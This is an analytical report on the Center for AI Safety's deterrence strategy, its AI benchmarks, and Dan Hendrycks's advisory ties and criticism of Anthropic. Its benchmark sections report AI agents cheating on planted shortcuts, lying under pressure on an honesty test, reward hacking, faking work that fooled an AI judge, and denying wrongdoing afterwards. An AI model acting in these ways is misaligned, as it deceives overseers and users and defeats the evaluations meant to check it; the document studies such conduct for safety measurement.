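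Published views on the likelihood of preventive conflict vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and RAND's Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that affect the risk of preventive war and apply them to AI.

Most of the debate is about the United States and China, but Russia may have the strongest motive for sabotage. Delaney notes that it cannot compete in AI any other way. Hendrycks and Khoja think that countries with weak AI programs might prefer war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's. Russia would have few advanced AI projects for others to threaten in return, so the threat under MAIM would hardly be mutual.

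The RAND researchers would rather make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to strike each other's programs, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. He calls this Resilient Equilibrium. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience, with Cold War deterrence as its model.

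This is nearly the opposite of the center's 2025 advice against hardening. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* holds that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. Hiding and hardening projects would weaken both conditions. Which advice is better depends largely on whether superintelligence can bring sudden dominance. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country gets an absolute advantage. In that case, leaving projects exposed to sabotage creates a danger without preventing another. But if sudden dominance is possible, hardening a project could make it impossible for anyone to stop.

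### How governments have behaved

Most American measures on frontier models in 2026, including the White House's testing framework and the proposed Frontier Act, were aimed at American companies. They would help Washington keep its side of a bargain with China, but they do not threaten foreign AI projects, so they are weak evidence that American officials think in terms of MAIM.

The administration's rhetoric about China fits a race better. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States will stay ahead. But Washington was still approving some sales of advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it thought a Chinese superintelligence was both close and a threat to its survival.

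Chinese officials do not appear to see the danger the theory expects them to see. According to Mazarr, most reports on official thinking say that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, rather than a moment when their country suddenly falls hopelessly behind. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race for it.

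These are outsiders' readings of Chinese opinion, and governments do not publish their plans for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think it safer to assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do. An older case offers some support for this. Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers treated the company's success as a sign of American state power. Beijing might therefore hold Washington responsible for a private company's recursion even if the government had no part in it.

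American security professionals worry about escalation, though for broader reasons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026, and 54 percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. Asked about nuclear weapons, 62 percent named mistaken or ambiguous AI-assisted warnings as a leading risk. The median respondent's best guess was that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2032.

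The survey supports the fear of misperception more than it supports MAIM. Most respondents expected AI to help cyberattackers more than defenders in the near term, which would make sabotage easier. But worrying about escalation in general doesn't amount to predicting that states will attack AI projects. The respondents were also a selected group, and the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for a pause in 2023, supported the project.

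Abecassis asked in April 2025 why, apart from export controls, no threats or attacks meant to stop AI progress were yet visible. Neither Hendrycks and Khoja nor these critics cite a confirmed state attack on a frontier AI project. Such attacks could have been kept secret, but the case for MAIM still depends on analogy.

### What would settle the dispute

Some of these disagreements could be resolved before anyone attacks a datacenter. Governments could test how well they can see each other's progress by having intelligence agencies predict what rival labs will release in the next six months. Another surprise on the scale of DeepSeek's would strengthen Arnold's case. Developers could also simulate attacks on their own training runs and measure how long recovery takes. Recovery within a few days would suggest that the critics are right about sabotage, while recovery that took many months would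 favor Hendrycks and Khoja.

It would also help to know how large the American lead is as AI takes over more research. If it stayed at a few months, rivals would have much less reason to attack, and Mazarr's gradual picture would look more accurate. A rapidly growing lead would give China the motive the theory assumes. It would then matter whether Beijing named a specific activity it would not tolerate, in public or through diplomats, and whether it began preparing to enforce that limit.

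Deterrence would be harder to confirm. If China never races for superintelligence, the threat of sabotage may have stopped it, or China may never have wanted to race. The most direct evidence would be a government's decision to abandon a planned recursion because it expected a rival to intervene. Records of such a decision would probably be secret, as many important Cold War records were for decades.

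## Whether the center's benchmarks inform policymakers

Several policies in the 2025 strategy, including the proposed ban on open models with an expert virologist's skills, depend on measuring what AI models can do. Between 2024 and 2026, the Center for AI Safety helped make seven relevant benchmarks, most of them with Scale AI, Alexandr Wang's former company.

Benchmark designers start with a broad fear, such as AI helping someone to build a biological weapon, and choose something narrower that they can observe, such as whether a model correctly answers practical questions about laboratory work. They write the questions, decide how to mark the answers, and find a reference point, often the score of human experts. An official can then base a rule on these scores, for instance that a developer must restrict any model that outscores the experts. A model's score measures only its performance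 on one set of tasks, so anyone who uses it to measure danger is assuming that danger rises with the score.

| Benchmark | Main partner | Size | Reference point | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (2024) | Scale AI | 3,668 multiple-choice questions | guessing: 25% | GPT-4: 82% in biology |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Scale AI | 2,500 questions | answers from the experts who wrote them | best model: under 10% |
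| MASK (2025) | Scale AI | about 1,500 examples | the model's own beliefs | no model honest in more than half of cases |
| Virology Capabilities Test (2025) | SecureBio, which led it | 322 questions | expert virologists: 22% | OpenAI's o3: 44% |
| Remote Labor Index (2025) | Scale AI | 240 freelance projects | a professional's finished work | best agent: 2.5% |
| Definition of AGI (2025) | academics and others | ten areas of ability | well-educated adult: 100% | GPT-5: 57% |
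| CheatBench (2026) | none | ten categories of task | none | cheating rates from 11% to 78% |

### Hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) covers biology, chemistry and computer security. Its designers left out the most dangerous information and asked about related knowledge, assuming that a model with the related knowledge would probably have the dangerous knowledge too. They released it with a method for making a model "unlearn" such knowledge, so developers could use the questions to test for it and to check whether it had been removed. But GPT-4, then already a year old, answered 82 percent of the biology questions correctly, which left little room for later models' biology scores to show an increase in risk.

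Choosing the right answer from four is also much easier than doing the work. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), led by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tested practical knowledge more directly by asking what to do when an experiment goes wrong, often with an image to interpret. Virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, about half the score of OpenAI's o3 model.

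The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a newer language model, shows how comparisons between models and experts can become less exact in use. Beam's developers started with a 279-question version of the VCT and left out the 172 questions that need images, so their score is based on 107. They warn readers not to treat it as a result for the whole benchmark, though they also rank Beam among the strongest models on the knowledge the test measures. On a second test, about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons, they note that the human experts answered only questions in their own fields. When a company reports that its model beats the experts, it may therefore be comparing scores on different sets of questions.

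Even a fair comparison would measure only advice, but building a weapon also requires practical skill. Suppose a laboratory project has ten steps that must all succeed. A beginner with a 50 percent chance at each step would finish about one time in 1,000. If AI advice raised every step to 80 percent, the chance of finishing would be about 11 percent, a hundredfold increase. If two of the steps depended on hands-on skill and stayed at 50 percent, it would be about 4 percent. An official cannot tell from a quiz score which of these cases is closest to the truth, although they suggest that good troubleshooting advice could matter a great deal.

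Evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also make the warning harder to dismiss. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols, lab-based troubleshooting, and answering open-ended questions.

How dangerous a knowledgeable model is also depends on who can use it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share an underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. A regulator needs scores for both, because a Mythos score would show what the model knows, while a Fable score would partly reflect how well the safeguards hold.

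### The hard exam

Humanity's Last Exam was meant to stay difficult after models had mastered older academic tests. Nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them researchers or people with advanced degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes by writing questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The organizers kept a question only if leading models had failed it. The best models scored under 10 percent when the exam was released in January 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached about 37 percent that November.

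Scores started low partly because the organizers had removed questions that models could answer. The low scores were therefore weak evidence of how far AI lagged behind human experts, most of whom would also fail nearly all questions outside their own fields. The later increase is better evidence of progress, since the questions stayed largely the same while the models changed.

Errors in the answers also affect what a score means. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29 percent of the text-only biology and chemistry questions. The organizers commissioned their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, which estimated expert disagreement at about 18 percent. They also promised continuing revisions. Errors on this scale hardly matter when the best model scores 9 percent, but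 they matter much more as scores approach the top. If 18 percent of the answers in a subject were wrong, a model that always answered correctly would score about 82 percent there, and a higher score would suggest that it had access to the answer key.

A difficult exam also gives developers a target, which is in tension with the center's early advice that safety research should not make AI generally more capable. Humanity's Last Exam measures academic ability, and companies advertise their scores on it when they release a model. The exam probably speeds progress less than this suggests, because companies would have wanted models to improve at mathematics and science anyway. The center and its partners defend the exam as a common reference point for scientists and policymakers, and they wrote that a high score would not by itself show that a model could do research independently. Even so, of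 the center's benchmarks, it is the one a safety-conscious developer would have the most reason to ignore.

### Lying and cheating

MASK, the honesty test, is easier to defend as a measure of safety because more capable models don't automatically score higher. The Center for AI Safety had found that most benchmarks, including many safety ones, largely track general capability. On MASK, it reported that larger models knew more but were no more honest. Telling models to be honest helped slightly, and changing their internal representations helped moderately, but neither eliminated the lying.

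*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests for dishonesty in AI agents' actions by giving each agent a task to complete honestly and planting an opportunity to cheat. In one task, the agent has to work out a photograph's location from visual clues, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Agents may explore and notice the pointer without penalty, but trying to read or use the file counts as cheating. In another task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them in its next step.

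The averages hide large differences between tasks, as four of the nine agents show:

| Agent | Mathematical research | Professional knowledge work | Software engineering | Overall, ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 55% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 100% | 0% | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 55% | 15% | 78% |

An official who saw only the last column might conclude that Opus 5.5 rarely cheats, and one who saw only the software engineering results would conclude the same about GPT-6 Sol. One of the ten categories measures how far an agent shifts its forecasts toward the user's views, so the overall figure is not strictly the share of tasks on which an agent cheated.

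Cheating rates also depend on the setup. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 42 percent in the company's own harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and 97 percent in a general-purpose one. Changing one sentence in the instructions for a chess game sharply reduced cheating. Telling agents not to cheat often helped, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work. Phan and colleagues deliberately left most prohibitions unstated, because people rarely list every form of dishonesty when they assign a task. The approach is closer to ordinary use, but it leaves more room to argue about whether an agent broke a rule. Without human results on the same tasks, it is hard to know how much worse the agents are than people under similar pressure.

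A later test produced much more reassuring results. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its tasks in 0.8 percent of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, asked whether this might be the end of reward hacking, which means exploiting a scoring system instead of doing the job. Less than three months before, CheatBench had put the earlier GPT-6 Astra at 47 percent. The newer model may well be more honest, but the two tests use different scenarios, so these figures don't show how much it improved. Phan and colleagues had cautioned that a low score on their benchmark shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

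### Paid work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, set out to measure automation using work that someone had paid for. They recruited 358 freelancers and bought samples of past jobs. They discarded more than half of the 550 projects they collected from the freelancers and combined the rest with projects from other sources. The final 240 include architectural plans, animations, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

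An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Three human evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted. The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had a rate of 2.5 percent, or six projects. Many of the failures were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

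The evaluators agreed with one another 94 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because they accepted so few projects. Two judges who each accepted 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

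Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent in the summer of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe (2026) reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that Anthropic published a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November, nearly twice the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If all 240 projects counted, the leading agent went from six acceptable results to 99 in about a year.

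Scores rose partly because the agents were given more resources. The first agents had a budget of at most $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, whereas Fable 5 had $150. By then the center was also allowing up to 24 hours per project and using a second agent to criticize the first one's work until it improved. The center argues that a weak setup would understate what models can do. That is a good reason for the changes if the purpose is to warn people, but it means the trend measures the combined effect of models, software and spending.

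The sample is also small. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, Fable 5's final score of 15.8 percent, which corresponds to 38 successes out of 240, would have a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points either way. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, gave an earlier score of 16.1 percent, which corresponds to 35 out of 218. American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). The center had said that even if Fable 5 failed all the missing projects, it would still have 14.6 percent and a clear lead.

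Human evaluation is expensive, so the center tried having an AI agent judge the work. It adjusted the agent until its verdicts matched human ones on older models, then used it on two newer models. The agent ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would see that the design was crude. A government that automated its testing to save money could overrate models in the same way.

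A correct score on the index can easily mislead readers who treat it as a forecast. *Beyond the Hype*, from a center of the United Nations University, presented the 2.5 percent result as a reality check on claims about AI. That reading was fair in 2025, but a ministry's plans based on it would have been badly out of date a year later. Hinchcliffe took the 41.3 percent result as a sign of an approaching "labor cliff," but cautioned that it did not mean AI could do 41 percent of the world's jobs.

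Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, explain why a high score on the index would not mean full automation. They expect AIs that score higher to be more useful in practice, but the index's projects are well defined and largely self-contained, whereas employees often have to work out what the task is. Mazeika and colleagues concede much of this. They excluded work that involves clients or a team, and wrote that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at other remote jobs.

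The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) attributes the gap between benchmark scores and real ability partly to tests that are easy to grade and to developers who train models to pass them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, though two of them led Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems because people grade the work and nearly all the projects are private, but it cannot measure how an agent would cope with an unclear assignment or a difficult colleague.

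### A score for general intelligence

Hendrycks and Khoja ruled out AGI as a red line because it had no agreed definition. A month later, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a precise one. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides that ability into ten equally weighted areas taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

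GPT-5 scored the full 10 points in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 in reasoning, and none in storing long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects to weighting its ten scores equally. A system can gain 9 points for processing information quickly while remembering nothing from one session to the next. Because the scores are added, a system without any lasting memory could reach 90 percent. If they were multiplied, GPT-5 would get zero.

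Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they published the ten separate scores, which makes the missing memory easy to see. They also say the score does not directly predict automation. Their definition lists abilities that anyone can assess by hand rather than a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can replace a test that has become too easy. But two evaluators might choose different tests and get different scores for the same model.

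*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough for an AI to meet it. This ambiguity matters for decisions because a system that waits for instructions and one that pursues projects on its own would pose very different problems for a government.

A more basic problem for deterrence is that the score measures what educated adults can do and deliberately excludes specialist expertise. An AI with poor memory could score well below 100 percent yet be better than any human at AI research and able to start an intelligence recursion. Another system could reach 100 percent without being especially good at AI research. The definition would therefore be a poor red line, although it makes arguments about AGI clearer.

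### Who uses the scores

In late 2025 the center began publishing its results on an AI Dashboard. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the dashboard's Risk Index averages scores from six tests, and a lower score is safer. The tests include MASK, a measure of overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam, and a set of VCT questions that a model should refuse to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest with a score of 33.6, while Gemini 3 Pro, which led the center's rankings for capability, ranked ninth for safety.

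The center runs the same tests on every model and averages the results into an index, which is useful for officials who want to compare companies. But in an average, a decrease in one danger can offset an increase in another. If a model became 30 points less overconfident about academic questions and 30 points more willing to help with risky virology, its index would not change.

Companies have made the most direct use of the center's tests. Beam's developers reported a VCT score, and Anthropic advertised its result on the Remote Labor Index. xAI went further in its 2025 risk management framework, which required a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK before release. This gave outsiders a specific threshold to check, but a model that lied under pressure in 49 percent of cases would pass, and xAI chose the threshold itself.

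The VCT has also reached governments through the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and some 30 countries support. The report cited the finding that o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on the test. This is a clear case of a benchmark informing policymakers, though it does not show that the benchmark led them to act.

Government testers have good reasons to build their own tests. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), write that evaluations can inform decisions about real-world use, but that agents can use their tools to cheat. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, warns that an agent with internet access may find the answers to a public benchmark. Britain's AISI measured cheating in its own cybersecurity tests before CheatBench appeared. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that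 all five models AISI examined took banned shortcuts and that, when asked afterwards, they said in less than half of cases that this was wrong.

The center may also have some influence through its partner, Scale AI. The US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, arranged for Scale AI to carry out independent evaluations in early 2025, but that does not show that officials relied on any of the tests the company had built with the center. The White House's testing framework is not public, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks noted in *AISN #79* (2026), so outsiders cannot check which tests it includes or what score would cause concern.

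### Research community or security strategy

Most of these benchmarks follow the center's early plan for building a field, which Hendrycks and Woodside described in 2022. Phan and colleagues say they hope CheatBench will encourage more work on measuring this kind of behavior and help efforts to reduce it make measurable progress.

The tests now provide a different kind of evidence. WMDP and Humanity's Last Exam are roughly as large as the two had recommended. The VCT and the Remote Labor Index have only a few hundred items each, which are expensive to produce but easier for a nonspecialist to understand. A minister who knows no machine learning can see what it means for an AI to outscore virologists or finish a freelancer's job. Mazeika and colleagues name policymakers among their intended readers.

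The benchmark papers also share authors with the security strategy. Wang was a senior author of the Remote Labor Index paper, and Eric Schmidt was one of 33 authors on the AGI definition paper. But shared authors are weak evidence of a shared purpose, and the benchmarks serve some parts of the strategy much better than others. WMDP and the VCT fit its nonproliferation proposals closely, because they test for the skills that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted to keep from terrorists.

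The benchmarks are much less useful for deterrence. None of the seven directly measures how much AI research a model can do on its own, which is what the strategy's main red line depends on. Testing a model also requires access to it. Washington can ask an American company for access before a release, but it cannot test an unreleased model in a Chinese datacenter. Until the two countries agree to inspections, a government can use the benchmarks to learn far more about its own companies than about its rival's.

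## Whether advising AI companies bought influence or cost independence

A company makes most of its safety decisions before anyone tests the finished model. An adviser can try to influence those decisions earlier, and Hendrycks advised AI companies for more than three years while he ran the center. He gave up his advisory posts shortly before he called for a pause in November 2026.

### The posts and their terms

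In 2023, after reports that Elon Musk would found a new AI company, later named xAI, the center's newsletter predicted more competition between developers and less time for safety. Hendrycks emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior employee there, to ask how xAI planned to approach the problem. A recruitment process followed, TIME reported, and Hendrycks did not meet Musk until late in the interviews. Hendrycks became xAI's safety adviser for $1 a year and took no equity, to avoid conflicts of interest.

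By November 2024 Hendrycks was also advising Alexandr Wang's company, Scale AI. Goldman reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (2024) that Scale paid him $12 a year, again without equity. Hendrycks said he and Scale had already been collaborating on research and model evaluations for a year. Goldman noted that Scale also gained an adviser close to Musk, whom Donald Trump had just chosen to lead a new effort to cut government spending.

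Hendrycks had a larger financial interest in Gray Swan, a security company that makes tools for auditing AI models. He was an investor during the 2024 debate over SB 1047, the California bill that the center's lobbying arm co-sponsored. The bill would have made large developers hire outside auditors, so critics said he could profit from a law he was promoting. He replied on X that he would sell his stake and continue as an unpaid adviser.

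Selling his investment was the right remedy for the financial conflict, but Hendrycks offered to do so only after opponents had raised the issue. That let them use the investment to discredit a bill whose merits did not depend on it. His $1 salary for advising xAI and Scale makes greed an unlikely motive, but it does nothing to prevent the risk that he might soften his criticism of the companies to keep his access.

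### The arguments over access

Hendrycks told TIME he joined xAI because he expected Musk's resources to make it a top-tier company whether or not he joined, and he preferred to be there advising on safety. His view of competition had not changed, and he raised the subject in his first meeting with Musk, who, he said, "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race."

A new company may also be easier to influence than an established one, because it has fewer habits to change. An adviser can recommend tests before engineers have designed a product without them, and can warn the chief executive directly about a danger instead of first persuading several layers of managers.

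In an online debate that year, a critic asked whether Hendrycks had considered advising xAI privately or referring it to someone else. The critic thought the center should be visibly neutral because it had chosen a name that made it sound like the field's representative and had organized the extinction statement. Opponents already described AI safety as a distraction promoted by the leading labs, and a formal tie to one of those labs would strengthen that suspicion even if it never affected Hendrycks's judgment.

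The critic also doubted xAI's founders. Musk had proposed making AI safe by making it extremely curious, reasoning that it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. If xAI mainly wanted to look responsible, a well-known adviser would help.

Private advice would have avoided some of this, but a leak would have created a different problem. With a public title, readers could at least take the connection into account. The case for sending somebody else is stronger, since a researcher without a campaigning organization could have given much of the same technical advice with less at risk.

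### What xAI did

The clearest sign of influence is the release threshold that xAI set in 2025 using MASK, the center's honesty test. The threshold was lenient, and Hendrycks may not have written the rule, but a company without a connection to him would have been less likely to choose that test.

xAI's record on legislation is mixed. Musk publicly supported SB 1047 in August 2024, when most of the large AI companies opposed it. He had called for AI regulation for years before he met Hendrycks, so the adviser deserves little credit for this. In July 2025, xAI agreed to the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and criticized other parts of the code as harmful to innovation. By 2026 the company, now part of SpaceX, was fighting California's transparency requirements in court.

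Some of the industry's most embarrassing failures involved Grok, xAI's chatbot. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. Days later, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report, and researchers at rival companies criticized the omission. Hendrycks said xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results at the time and had to rely on his word instead of a published report. Around the end of that year, users got Grok to produce sexualized images of real women and of children.

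These failures are weaker evidence about the dangers Hendrycks worries about most, such as help with biological weapons, and they do not show how xAI would have behaved without him. But his access does not seem to have given him much control over what the company released, and xAI could not expect much of his time for $1 a year.

There is better evidence that Hendrycks kept his independence. CheatBench, the center's September 2026 test of dishonest behavior, gave Grok 4.7 the worst average of any agent. Hendrycks co-wrote the paper and was still advising AI companies at the time. An adviser who wanted to protect xAI could have delayed the paper or left Grok out.

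### Wang's and Schmidt's interests

Hendrycks's co-authors on the 2025 strategy paper had far larger stakes in AI than he did. Wang's Scale AI sold data to leading developers and worked for the US military. On March 5, 2025, the day the paper came out, the Defense Department announced a contract with Scale for Thunderforge, a project to bring AI agents into military planning. The paper recommended more use of AI in command and control. Six weeks earlier, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that America must win "the AI war."

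In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale, and Wang left to lead Meta's work on superintelligence. The following month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, though slowly. Wang had co-authored a paper warning about fully automated AI research, and within months he was running a laboratory that might eventually carry it out. Taking the job did not contradict the paper, which allowed companies to develop AI short of that point, but it gave him strong reasons to place the red line as late as possible.

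Eric Schmidt had run Google, invested in Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, and later founded a company that develops military drones. *Superintelligence Strategy* called for a drone supply free of Chinese parts, which would help American manufacturers, including Schmidt's company.

None of this makes the recommendations wrong. Many analysts who had no drone company of their own worried about Chinese parts after watching the war in Ukraine, and some of the paper's other proposals would have cost AI companies money by making developers liable for catastrophes and requiring chipmakers to track their products. But the paper does not propose a limit on ordinary large training runs, the measure that would have hurt Wang's customers most. Hendrycks called for one in 2026, without either co-author. That year's escapes and faster progress are enough to explain the change, but it is also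 reasonable to suspect that the partnership narrowed the options in 2025.

### The end of the posts

Constantin reported, citing the panel's moderator, that Hendrycks stopped advising several AI companies on November 18, 2026, hours before he called for a pause. His complaint that companies had blocked narrower rules probably helps explain why he left. He also could hardly help companies train their next models safely while asking the government to forbid the training.

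The center published an attack on Anthropic the day he resigned his advisory posts. If he had still been advising Anthropic's competitors, the company could have dismissed the criticism as a rival's work. His resignation removed the formal conflict only a few hours before publication, so work on the criticism must have begun while he still held the posts.

Hendrycks had already been criticizing the companies' motives. In September, Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Utilitarians believe the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. If AIs can be happy and computers can run trillions of them, a utilitarian might conclude that the AIs' happiness would outweigh the loss of humanity.

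The argument works only if AIs are conscious and the utilitarian thinks that creating new happy beings can make up for killing existing ones, which many utilitarians reject. It would also be very hard to show that such beliefs drive a company's decisions. In 2023 Hendrycks had called competitive pressure the largest source of risk, and that pressure would push companies to take risks whatever their staff believed about moral philosophy. The essay's more important implication is that, if Hendrycks is right, hiring people who care deeply about the long-term future could make a laboratory more dangerous.

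### The MisAnthropic Statement

The center attacked Anthropic in a short public letter, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The letter accuses the company of warning about recursively self-improving AI while racing to build it first. It also says Anthropic uses safety branding to attract investors and employees, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for self-serving regulation.

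The center released it the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *AISN #86* reports that the offering raised more than $81 billion and was the largest ever (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Investors were deciding that week how much Anthropic's reputation was worth, so the charge about branding was most likely to be noticed then.

The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, an economist, and Sheldon Glashow, a physicist, as well as three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Leaders of groups that campaign for a pause signed alongside people who want AI built as fast as possible. Hendrycks said they "disagree on almost everything" but all saw the danger in a company that confuses its own dominance with the greater good (Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026).

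Such a broad coalition makes the letter harder to attribute to one faction. It also makes the letter a poor guide to what Anthropic should do, since some signatories want the company to stop training models and others want it to stop asking for regulation. A few run technology companies themselves. Babuschkin, whom Hendrycks had emailed in 2023, signed as a co-founder of xAI and the head of a new firm, River AI. Thomas Wolf signed as a co-founder of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, while Anthropic keeps its weights private.

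The center could have been more direct about its own role. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center said it had "joined" a coalition that day. It later said in its newsletter that it had led the effort, and the statement's website lists the center's email addresses as contacts. Its leading role was hardly a secret, but an organization that accuses another of misleading publicity should have stated it plainly from the start.

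#### The charge of racing

Much of the first charge is beyond dispute. Anthropic builds some of the world's most capable models, uses them in its own research, and has warned about where this could lead. The center added in its announcement that Anthropic had described recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. Jacob Coxon had made a similar accusation when he resigned, according to Fortune (2026).

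It is less clear whether Anthropic's conduct is hypocritical. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both called for slower development in September. A company can want a rule that binds everyone and refuse to follow it alone without contradicting itself.

MIRI's Nate Soares, who signed the letter, challenges that defense in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026). He argues that anyone who builds superintelligence because others would do it worse has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make this necessary, and he thinks Anthropic's leaders have failed in that duty. Soares writes that when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could really kill everyone, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon, and came closest to answering when he called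 the chance of things going wrong "not all that high."

Soares's standard is demanding, but it suits a company that justifies its existence by its effect on the rest of the industry. Amodei's essays and proposed legislation count in Anthropic's favor under that standard, despite an evasive answer on national television that counts against it.

Hendrycks had defended joining xAI with a smaller version of the same argument. The scale is very different, since an unpaid or nearly unpaid adviser does little to speed up a company, while Anthropic trains frontier models. But he cannot reject the argument entirely without also rejecting his own decision in 2023.

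#### The charge of weakened pledges

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. It dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough, arguing that a company that paused alone would fall behind other developers and do little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and the faster pace becomes a reason to loosen them further.

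The pledge became weaker in the most important respect. A promise to stop regardless of competitors is valuable because keeping it requires a sacrifice. Anthropic withdrew that promise when the sacrifice had become real, and outsiders lost much of their reason to trust a voluntary policy.

Anthropic announced this change, news outlets reported it, and the center wrote about it at the time, so the word "quietly" does not fit. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called it "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business." She had long thought the company focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm its products could already do, so her criticism does not depend on sharing the center's fears.

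Anthropic's later publicity gives the branding charge more support. In September, responding to Coxon, the company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to the policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The article says the policy sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards, but that description omits that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally seven months earlier.

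Older complaints concern Anthropic's openness with its staff. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective altruism, reports that Anthropic put confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses into severance agreements and backed off only after the public criticized OpenAI for a similar practice. The post also calls Anthropic's governance weak and too open to investors' influence. These are a critic's allegations, based partly on accounts from former employees, but such clauses would matter because outsiders can only partly check the company's safety claims.

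#### The charge of self-serving lobbying

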